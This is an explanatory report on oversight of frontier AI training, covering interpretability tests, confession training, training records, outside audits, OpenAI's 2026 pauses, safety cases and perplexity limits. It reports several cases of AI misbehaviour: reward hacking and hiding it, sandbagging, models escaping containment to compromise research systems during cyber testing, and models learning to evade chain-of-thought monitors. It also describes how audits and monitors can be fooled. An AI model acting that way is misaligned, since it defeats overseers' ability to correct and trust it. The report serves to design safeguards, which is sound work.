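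The developer could run this test on saved copies as well as the finished model. Training the tool for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, which is trivial for a frontier company, though a frontier model would need much more. Using the tool costs more than training it, because describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million tokens, so engineers can only take samples.

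A developer could also get a clean result by examining the wrong layer of the model. Anthropic tested the tool on a model that researchers had trained to exploit errors in its scoring system and to conceal this. Automated auditors could identify the cause of the model's odd habits without seeing the training data when the tool read activations from just before the middle of the model. Tools that read a layer two-thirds of the way through revealed some of the habits but no reference to the scoring system. The requirement should therefore specify several layers or let the tester choose.

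### Training a model to confess

Confession training relies on the model's own account. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request and is then instructed to report on its answer. The report lists what the answer should have done, whether it did so, and any doubts. A separate scorer rewards the report only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore earn a reward for admitting it without losing the reward for its answer.

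*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that admitting to cheating is usually easier for a model than inventing a lie that convinces the scorer. OpenAI tested this with a scorer that was bad at counting. When asked for sentences of exactly 12 words, the model learned to fool the scorer by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The same scorer graded the model's confessions, yet they became more honest, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

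Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports a 4.4 per cent probability that the model broke an instruction and didn't confess. As worded, this is a share of all answers. If the model broke instructions in 20 per cent of them, it would have hidden 22 per cent of its violations. A requirement should limit the share of violations that the model hides. It could, for instance, demand that the model confess to at least 95 of 100 known violations and falsely confess after no more than 2 of 100 answers that broke no rule.

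Models can confess falsely. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama model claimed to have four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, in answer to 17.5 to 20 per cent of relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so for at most 2.5 per cent. Questions should also concern a specific answer the model has given. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that when researchers describe a situation in general terms and ask models how they would behave, the replies barely correlate with what the models do.

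Testers can check the requirement only after some confession training, but they can repeat the check on saved copies of the model. The training took little extra computing in OpenAI's experiments, but it changes the same weights that the model uses for its ordinary work and could make that work worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporting in a separate add-on that engineers switch off while the model answers.

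A model can technically comply by mentioning a violation vaguely among its doubts, or by admitting what it did but not why. After training, one of OpenAI's models got worse by this measure on tests of sandbagging. It often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it did so to avoid a score that would have stopped its release. Barak and colleagues also concede that a model might confess honestly when asked about known problems but never mention others that nobody thought to ask about.

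Confessions still have an advantage for planning because they might survive a change of architecture. In OpenAI's tests, they worked even when the model wrote no chain of thought. A related method trains agents to file a report while they are misbehaving. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) reports that this cut undetected successful attacks by GPT-4.1 from 56 to 6 per cent. But these are small experiments, and a model that was deliberately deceiving its developer would have the strongest reason to lie convincingly in its confession.

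### Whether to make these requirements binding

Some researchers doubt that anyone will explain large models by taking them apart. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called the attempt a "misguided quest" in the title of a 2025 essay, which *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) lists among its references. Gao and colleagues are much more hopeful, but they accept that capable models may do complex things in ways that can't be described simply. If so, a binding requirement would either stop development or, more likely, push developers towards the measure that is easiest to satisfy. It could also commit them to the wrong method. A rule written in November 2025 might well have required sparse models, and within a year Steerling was a partial alternative at a tiny fraction of the cost.

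The case for acting early is that ordinary training rewards only prediction, so researchers who examine a finished model are looking for a structure it wasn't trained to have. Steerling's designers did train for such a structure, and they built the list of concepts they needed because none existed at that scale. But they had chosen the goal themselves and wanted to reach it. A developer that resented the requirement could have stopped at 87.6 per cent and claimed to have met it.

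The sceptics are right to object to requirements that name a method, and to relying on any of these explanations to justify a dangerous use. Their argument is much weaker against a requirement to run a test. A developer can commit now to testing probes, confessions and translated activations on every frontier model, with planted misbehaviour and a fixed limit on false alarms, and to recording the failures. It could set a binding pass mark once a method, tested on models its designers haven't worked with, catches cases missed by a monitor that reads only text and actions. The first pass mark could be low, because a tool that catches 30 of every 100 fabrications the ordinary monitor missed is worth having, provided that nobody is reassured when it finds nothing, since it misses the other 70.

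## Requirements for records, access and outside audit

A developer can repeat most tests on a finished model, but some evidence from training is lost unless someone arranges to keep it. An investigator can test an early version of a model for concealment only if engineers saved a copy, and can learn what input a scorer received in week six of training only if the training system logged it.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that engineers can in principle regenerate an ordinary program's build log by building the program again. Model training is slightly random, so a repeat run won't produce quite the same model, and few developers would pay for a second frontier run to answer an auditor's question. Developers therefore have to decide what to record before anything goes wrong.

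### Five records to plan in advance

| Record | Question it lets an auditor answer | What the developer loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) | When did the model start behaving this way? | The chance to test earlier versions or restart from a sound one |
| Data provenance (sources, filters and versions of the training data) | Did the model learn this from its data, and from which part? | The means to find the cause and remove it |
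| Every version of the reward code | What did training reward at each point in the run? | Evidence about what the model had an incentive to do |
| Transcripts that nobody can alter unnoticed | What did the model do, and on whose instructions? | Assurance that a harmless-looking session really was harmless |
| A list of every later use of the model's outputs | Which other models and systems might share this fault? | A way to tell which successors need checking |

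Anthropic's case of the model that answered in Russian shows why data provenance matters. The researchers could confirm their suspicion because they still had the faulty training examples. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording where each part of the data came from, how the developer collected and filtered it, and which version the developer used for training. It also recommends recording who approved the run and any waivers for particular data sources. Waivers are especially useful to an auditor because they show where someone knew about a problem and accepted it.

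Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence. The first is that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers. No test of the finished model can establish this, but reward records can support it. An auditor needs the reward code and a log of what the scorers received, because a technical fault can give a scorer text that should have been withheld, as happened at Anthropic.

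*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends logging an agent's inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning, including the plans it rejected, and protecting the log against tampering. This advice is about agents in use, but it matters at least as much for agents that work on the developer's own systems, since they might be able to edit their own logs.

The list of later uses is the easiest of the five to forget. Developers train new models on text from old ones and use old models to grade new ones. If investigators find that a model learned to conceal shortcuts, they need to know which later models were trained on its output, and they can't learn this from the later models' weights. Companies already keep registries of their models, including "student" models trained to imitate others. They would also need to record where they used each model's text as training data and which models each one graded.

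### Checking that the records are genuine

A developer could keep a complete set of records and still falsify them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) defines the full record of a run as a training transcript:

T = {M, D, W}

M is the settings (including the random seed), D is the training data in order, and W is the information the run produced, such as saved checkpoints. A verifier could in theory repeat the run from M and D and compare the result with the final model. But this would cost as much as the original run, and the developer would have to hand over its most valuable secrets.

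In proof of learning, an auditor repeats only part of the run. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the logged data, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. If a developer divides a run into 200 equal segments, an auditor can repeat 10 of them, chosen at random, for 5 per cent of the original computation. If the developer falsified 20 segments, the auditor has about a two in three chance of catching at least one. If the developer falsified only the segment in which it tried a forbidden reward, the chance of catching it is 5 per cent.

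*SciCheck* (2026) recounts that researchers soon found ways to forge logs that pass this check with less computation than honest training requires. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines several checks to catch the forgeries known at the time. One check uses the fact that a model usually fits data it has just seen better than data from elsewhere in the run. If a checkpoint doesn't show this pattern, the verifier examines that segment of training more closely and may rerun it.

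A hash chain is a simpler safeguard that reveals later edits to a log. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) warns that an intact chain shows only that nobody edited the log after writing it, so the log could still have been false from the start. The log format also needs a trial before the real run. In an early version of the paper's system, the fingerprint included an irrelevant counter and label, so two runs with identical training looked different.

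Repeating segments of training exposes trade secrets, because the auditor needs the actual checkpoints and data. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for auditing smaller training jobs, has this limitation. Its published archive lists 172 large files by location and fingerprint but leaves them out. Without the checkpoints, readers can inspect the recorded audit decisions but can't rerun all the audits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes repeating segments in a data centre that both sides trust. It also suggests having individual chips save occasional snapshots of the weights, which would make forgery harder, but estimated that this was one to five years away.

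### Storage and theft

A frontier developer can afford to keep its checkpoints. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each checkpoint takes 14 bytes per parameter, which covers the weights and the extra numbers needed to resume training. One checkpoint is then 14 terabytes, and 200 are 2,800 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing all 200 costs $56,000 a month, which is trivial compared with the cost of the run. Text costs even less to store, since a billion training attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take about 40 terabytes.

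Theft is a more serious objection, because every checkpoint is a working model that a thief could run without the developer's monitors, and 200 of them give security staff far more to protect. *SciCheck* reduces the number by publishing one combined fingerprint for all the checkpoints in an epoch (a pass through the training data) and keeping only the segments that a verifier later selects. This works well for catching forgery, but an investigator who returns a year later with a new question, such as when the model began hiding its shortcuts, may find that the relevant checkpoint no longer exists. A frontier run may also pass through most of its data only once, so its developer would need a shorter unit than an epoch.

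A reasonable compromise is to keep every checkpoint for a limited time, then delete most of them, keeping those from just before each change of reward.

### What an outside audit can conclude

A company's internal records give outsiders little assurance until someone independent examines them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The paper's cost figures are its own rough estimates.

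| Level | Typical audit | Can detect | Cannot detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks testing one system from outside, with some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed training runs; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal records, samples of logs and staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
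| AAL-3, high | Years, with access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring | Several million a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, as far as the verification tools allow | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised chips | Several million a year |

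Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They were uncertain when either would become feasible, but thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

The recommended levels are too low to verify some of the most important oversight requirements. At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept the company's own statements about training, so they would have to trust its claim that no reward depended on the reasoning text. At AAL-2, they could sample the logs but might miss a fault that affects only one type of task. A developer could solve this without giving auditors full access, for example by giving an AAL-2 auditor every scorer log from one run while still restricting access to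 the weights.

An audit can also reach a correct conclusion about the wrong version of a model. A company may have dozens of versions, and the one it shows auditors may be the best behaved. An AAL-2 auditor therefore checks that the tested model is the one customers use. That check wouldn't cover a more powerful prototype that only employees can use, so a requirement should specify which versions the audit includes.

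### How much access an auditor needs

Auditors usually ask for more access to a model's workings, and companies usually resist. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how well more queries or a more powerful auditing tool could make up for limited access.

For each of three audit tasks, the researchers trained a probe, a small neural network, to act as the auditor. They varied how many queries the probe could use, how many parameters it had and how much of the model it could see. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's output. Higher levels added the model's probabilities or raw scores, and then its internal layers one at a time, starting with the layer closest to the output. The researchers repeated every combination 64 times.

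In a fairness audit of 1,650 small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, the probe estimated how differently each model treated two groups. Extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the difference between two groups' results is already visible in the outputs.

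The results were very different when a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to another input. The measure here was AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A probe that saw only the final prediction scored 0.5, the same as guessing, however many queries it had. Adding the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, adding the last internal layer raised it by 0.06, and adding the first internal layer raised it by another 0.05.

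The lie detection experiments used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A probe with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer averaged 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 average of a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. With both 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the probe reached 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

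The probes were tested on the same kind of lie they had trained on, so these results would be weak support for a company arguing that auditors need only one layer. On unfamiliar kinds, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access. For one kind, in which a model deliberately chose a wrong answer when its user stated a harmful aim, two of the probes did no better than guessing. More training data often made these results worse, probably because the probes learned details specific to the original lies. Audit terms should therefore let auditors run tests that the developer hasn't seen, and should ask for access to more than one layer where that is affordable.

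"Compute" in this study means the size of the probe, so the results don't suggest that auditors can do without computing power for other work, such as repeating segments of training or running thousands of agent tests. Goyal and colleagues measured only model access and left documents, logs and training data for future work. An auditor would need those records to check most requirements on a training run.

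### Access in practice, and who pays

Terms of access changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they had only the report to work from. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Three METR researchers investigating the Hugging Face incident that August had six days and seven agreed questions.

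In September, the heads of several frontier companies promised to host "embedded" evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic gave METR such access in October, according to Abdullahi's (2026) *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms gave less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised. One evaluator, Transluce, describes a six-week pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, with its staff working at OpenAI's offices to review the company's alignment tests. Six weeks is enough to review a set of tests but not to follow a long training run. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with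 detailed public reports at least every quarter.

An evaluator that depends on the company it evaluates for access or income has a reason to soften its findings. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Brundage and colleagues point out that even with a fixed fee, an auditor may suspect that it will lose the next contract if its report is harsh. They recommend that audit firms avoid depending on any one client, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. A long contract that the developer can't easily cancel would also help, because the auditor could publish several unwelcome reports before needing a renewal.

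### An internal audit function

Outsiders will never see most of a developer's records, so someone inside the company should check them too. Internal auditors are the company's employees or contractors, but they report to its board instead of the managers whose work they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main choices.

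| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| What to audit | The model, the systems around it, or the company's decisions | Model audits give the most direct evidence but go out of date fastest |
| Who does it | Employees, an outside firm, or both | Employees can see more secrets; outsiders are more credible |
| How often | Yearly, quarterly, after an incident, or continuously by software | Frequent audits stay current but take up engineers' time |
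| What auditors see | Policies, procedures, staff and incident records, or technical material such as weights | Less access means auditors can judge the plan but not whether it works |

They favour an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. This lets the company keep its most sensitive material with its own auditors while outsiders check the internal auditors' work. For technical material, they suggest a clean room, a secure computer system that records everything auditors do and prevents them from copying anything.

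A yearly audit would be too slow for a training run. By one cited figure, companies release major models roughly every 110 days, so about three could come out between audits. The audit of decisions can stay annual, but software should check training logs continuously, and a new kind of reward should prompt a short review.

Gomez and colleagues also describe the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Equifax had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, but attackers exploited known security flaws that it had left unpatched. An AI developer could similarly log every scorer's input and never read the logs. Reading them isn't enough either, because human auditors in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) achieved an AUROC of only 0.588. The board should therefore test its log readers with planted violations, as engineers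 test a monitor.

### Sharing information before and during training

Audits usually reach the public after training, when it is too late to influence the design. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training" and to share information about how they do so. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes what they should share before a frontier run starts:

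- the expected start and end dates, and the amount of computing;
- a description of the training data, including any biological data and protections against tampering;
- the expected capabilities and whether they approach a risk threshold;
- how the company will watch for unexpected capabilities and risks during training;
- the location, owner, power source and size of the computing cluster;
- security measures;
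- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

Belfield would make some of this public and give the full details only to trusted bodies such as the company's home government. Dates and computing budgets could help competitors guess when a model will be released and what it cost, and a full account of security measures could help attackers. He argues that reporting would take little extra work because companies already have the information.

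Governments could also check the reported figures against each other. Suppose a company reports a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, for a total of about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company had declared only 10²⁶, which would take those chips about 30 days, officials could ask what the chips were doing for the other 60 days.

But the list covers little about oversight. A company could report everything on it without disclosing that its new model reasons almost entirely in its internal states, or that a reward will depend on the reasoning text. A better version would add the planned opaque serial depth, any exceptions to the rule on rewards, and the monitorability pass marks. Companies could report these to a government in confidence.

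### A short audit specification

A developer could turn all this into a specification and agree on it with an auditor before training. The retention periods and access rights below are illustrative.

| Record | Keep for | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints, weekly and before each change of reward | Weekly ones until a year after release; the others while the model or any successor trained on its output is in use | Auditors run tests in the developer's data centre but can't copy weights |
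| Data versions, filters and waivers | While the model is in use, plus three years | Auditors search the data in a clean room; the home government receives a summary |
| Reward code and scorer inputs | Five years | Internal and outside auditors can read everything |
| Transcripts of agents working inside the company | Two years; flagged sessions until the investigation ends | Auditors can read everything except masked personal data |
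| Later uses of the model's outputs | Permanently | Auditors, and teams that build on the model |

Gomez and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit finding that a company deleted important logs before investigators could see them. They suggest keeping flagged sessions for perhaps 90 days. Transcripts need to be kept longer here, because nobody would have flagged a session of subtle sabotage at the time.

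The specification also needs some rules about how people use the records:

- Before the run, an auditor picks a trial action and traces it to a model version, its instructions and the reward code then in force. Training waits until this works.
- The developer sends fingerprints of new checkpoints and logs to an outside body every day, so it can't quietly replace them later.
- Any report of a serious incident stops all scheduled deletion.
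- The board appoints the outside auditor for three years at a fixed fee. The auditor decides what to publish, apart from agreed trade secrets and security details, and states how much the developer removed.
- A named employee outside the training team reads a random sample of logs every week. Each quarter, the internal auditors plant ten violations in a marked copy of the logs and tell the board how many the reader found.

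## Deciding whether a training run may start or continue

A pass mark or a logging rule constrains a developer only if someone has to stop the run when the model misses the mark or the records break the rule. OpenAI halted work on its most capable models several times in 2026, and in September it published guidelines for deciding when such work may go ahead.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' full ability to carry out cyberattacks, with their safeguards reduced. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each job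 before letting it resume.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, which had played no part in the incident. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches that level. At the level below, it restricts only release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the safeguards were ready. OpenAI therefore acted without proof that Astra was Critical. If it had waited for proof, it would have kept training a possibly Critical model under weaker security.

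Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI was also delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. A broader pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. That pause came after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

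### What monitoring a run costs

OpenAI used the August pause to extend its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. A model could therefore keep running for about an hour after the system first detected a problem.

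OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely between jobs. Inference means running a model to produce output, rather than adjusting its weights. If monitored inference made up half of a run's computing, monitoring would add about 10 per cent to the run's total compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its total computing the system covers. A spokesperson said that customers wouldn't pay for the monitoring.

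A company can budget for a cost of this size before a run starts, but not for a requirement that multiplies the computing bill a hundredfold, such as using sparse models. The figure covers only computing, though. OpenAI also reported great cost and delay from rebuilding its research systems to meet the new security standards.

### The September guidelines

OpenAI published its guidelines on 28 September, during the second pause. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

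Before the incident, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and it counted design and training as development. But engineers in other industries normally write safety cases for deployment, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case for a training run is about a model that doesn't exist yet. It has to cover what the model might do on the developer's computers during the run and any lasting habits it might learn.

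The guidelines divide the argument into three parts, which 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026) describes in detail:

- Alignment training: the team reviews its data and tunes its scorers so that the run is less likely to teach bad behaviour. Agents look for training tasks that a model could exploit, and researchers track whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.
- Containment: several layers of security surround the model, and attackers working for the company keep probing them. The developer stores transcripts from training, evaluation and internal use in a form that nobody can alter.
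- Monitoring: a system catches as many known kinds of misbehaviour as possible, and each high-priority alert has a deadline for a response.

Someone from another team then looks for holes in the safety case, estimates the risk independently, and writes up the results in a dissent, which the training team must answer. This is a good rule because the training team knows the run best but also wants it to happen, so a reviewer who read only its safety case would mostly see reasons to proceed.

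The case, the dissent and the reply go to senior reviewers, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of 2025, an internal advisory group made recommendations that OpenAI's leaders could approve or reject. Leaders could overrule a head of safety who objected under that arrangement, but not one who held a veto.

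An approved run may still have to pause. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically. The developer should also have a plan ready for pausing every run that relied on a safety case if someone finds a problem that could invalidate that case, such as a new security flaw. IT之家 adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or scoring other models. The senior managers in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews reflect this.

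An engineer can prevent the automatic pause by acknowledging an alert without investigating it. A developer could therefore set a second deadline for resolving each alert and stop the run if the alert is still unresolved by then, even if someone has acknowledged it.

A larger gap is that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning, which comes after the developer has chosen the architecture and paid for pretraining. If the architecture hid most of a model's reasoning, the reviewers wouldn't see it until after pretraining. They could veto the next stage, but they couldn't ask for a different architecture without discarding most of the work. A requirement that limits the architecture therefore needs its own review before pretraining.

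### What was in force by November

In September, OpenAI said it was still putting the guidelines in place. The clearest evidence of progress since then is on containment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that by 18 November OpenAI was training its frontier models without internet access, that work stopped automatically if monitors detected a model reaching the internet, and that staff could halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. The automatic stop removes the wait of up to an hour for the kind of breach that caused the September pause.

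OpenAI also said that it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. These reviews are easier to enforce than a judgement in the middle of a run, because an engineer has to request something that a reviewer can refuse, such as access for several thousand colleagues.

The vetoes and written dissents are harder to assess from outside. A veto nobody uses could mean teams prepare their cases well, or that reviewers don't dare to refuse. A developer could help outsiders judge by publishing how many cases reviewers rejected or sent back, and how often a dissent changed the plan.

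### A safety case built on the chain of thought

OpenAI's guidelines list what a safety case should cover, but leave open how the evidence adds up to a conclusion. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, sets out an argument with two premises:

1. Without its chain of thought, the model can't cause a catastrophe.
2. If the model uses its chain of thought to work out how to cause one, a monitor will catch it.

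Schulz's example is a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's computers. If it can't plan the escape without writing the plan down, the monitor reads the plan. The text can leave out harmless steps, as long as the model can't do the dangerous reasoning without being caught.

The argument needs both premises to hold, so a developer who is 90 per cent confident in each may be only 80 per cent confident in the conclusion if the two would fail in different circumstances. The argument also covers only one danger at a time. A model that could do harm in some way that doesn't require written reasoning would need a separate argument.

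To test the first premise, a developer runs its usual tests of dangerous capabilities while preventing the model from reasoning in text. Blocking the chain of thought isn't enough, because the model can also reason in its answer, which would make it look more dangerous than it is without written reasoning. Underestimating the model is a worse mistake, and easier to make. Some models do better when they can produce meaningless filler tokens, which give them extra computation without readable content, so a test that forbids filler may understate their abilities. A model might also underperform on purpose.

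This premise has weakened since Schulz wrote, because Astra raised UK AISI's estimate of the mathematics models can do without written working, from problems that take a skilled person about six minutes to problems that take about 30. Suppose a developer judges that planning serious sabotage would take a skilled person an hour, and allows for another fivefold increase in its next model. If its current model can do six-minute problems, the forecast for the next is 30 minutes and the run can go ahead. If its current model can already do 30-minute problems, the forecast is 150 minutes, which exceeds the hour, so the premise fails before training starts. The hour is arbitrary, and mathematics may be a poor guide to sabotage, but a developer that relies on the premise needs a threshold like this and a reason for it.

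For the second premise, Schulz favours a method by Emmons and colleagues, who gave models more and more help in hiding their reasoning. They described the monitor to the models, suggested ways to fool it, gave them private space to plan, and used an automated program to refine the attempts. Each kind of help made the models better at evading the monitor, and with enough reinforcement learning against it, they evaded it completely.

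Any monitor would fail if the test gave the model unlimited help, so a developer has to decide how much help is fair. Schulz argues that for a monitor on a widely used model, the test should include every kind of help that fits in a prompt, because such a model will probably come across papers on how to hide reasoning. If any prompt helps the model hide its reasoning from the monitor, the developer must assume that the model can evade it.

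By that standard, a safety case based only on the chain of thought would probably fail for Astra, which could evade its monitors when instructed to. But Astra couldn't hide mathematics that needed written working from a monitor that read everything, so the second premise may still hold for reasoning the model can't do silently. The amount of such reasoning is shrinking as the first premise weakens. Developers can partly compensate with containment and detectors that read internal activity, as OpenAI has done, and a safety case should state how much it relies on each.

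The second premise is harder to rely on during a run, because the models in those experiments learned to evade the monitor through reinforcement learning. Schulz notes that nobody can yet rigorously compare the pressure in such a test with the pressure in ordinary training. A result from week two may no longer be true in week eight, so approval to continue should rest on tests of a recent saved copy of the model.

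### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on pretraining. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) links the timing to an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis and to METR's finding that research at Anthropic had sped up sharply. Many researchers feared that models would soon be designing their successors.

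Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that developers should therefore track how well it does so. For a text of N tokens, the log-perplexity, also called the loss, is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | all earlier tokens)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token tᵢ that actually came next. Perplexity itself is e^L, if the logarithm is natural, as is usual. At a loss of 0.99 the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and at 0.70 between about two.

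OpenAI measures this on its own code, which it keeps out of training. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, reports what the company saw at different levels:

| Loss on OpenAI's code | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Make productive use of a chain of thought |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
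| About 0.76 | Solve long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Nobody predicted which ability would appear at which level. This supports setting a limit, because a developer that waits for a test to reveal a dangerous ability has to know what to test for.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

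Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. A developer can forecast it from smaller runs, so the limit can take effect before the money is spent. Perplexity also reflects gains from using computing power more efficiently, which limits on computing power miss. And because lower perplexity goes with a greater ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning, the trigger tracks one way that chain-of-thought monitoring fails.

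OpenAI could reach the limit soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that its loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate, but takes less than five months at the new one. Pachocki himself doubts that work on alignment and monitoring will keep up with the fastest possible progress in pretraining, so a limit set sincerely would probably mean a long wait.

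### What the proposals leave open

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, broadened the proposal on 30 November. They called for successive thresholds for how far AI may exceed human abilities, measured by perplexity and other tests. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would cover how well people can monitor the model.

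All of OpenAI's schemes contain a trigger, which forces a decision, and some evidence that lets the work go on. They differ in how much of each they specify:

| Scheme | Trigger | Evidence needed to go on | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preparedness Framework*, 2025 | A model in development reaches Critical capability | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | OpenAI's leaders, with advice |
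| September guidelines | Any frontier reinforcement learning run, an unanswered alert, or a new flaw in the safety case | A safety case that answers the dissent | Senior reviewers, each with a veto |
| Pachocki's proposal | A perplexity limit, with other measurements | A milestone in understanding and monitoring | Left open |
| Statement of 30 November | Successive thresholds of capability | Adequate safeguards, starting with monitorability | Left open |

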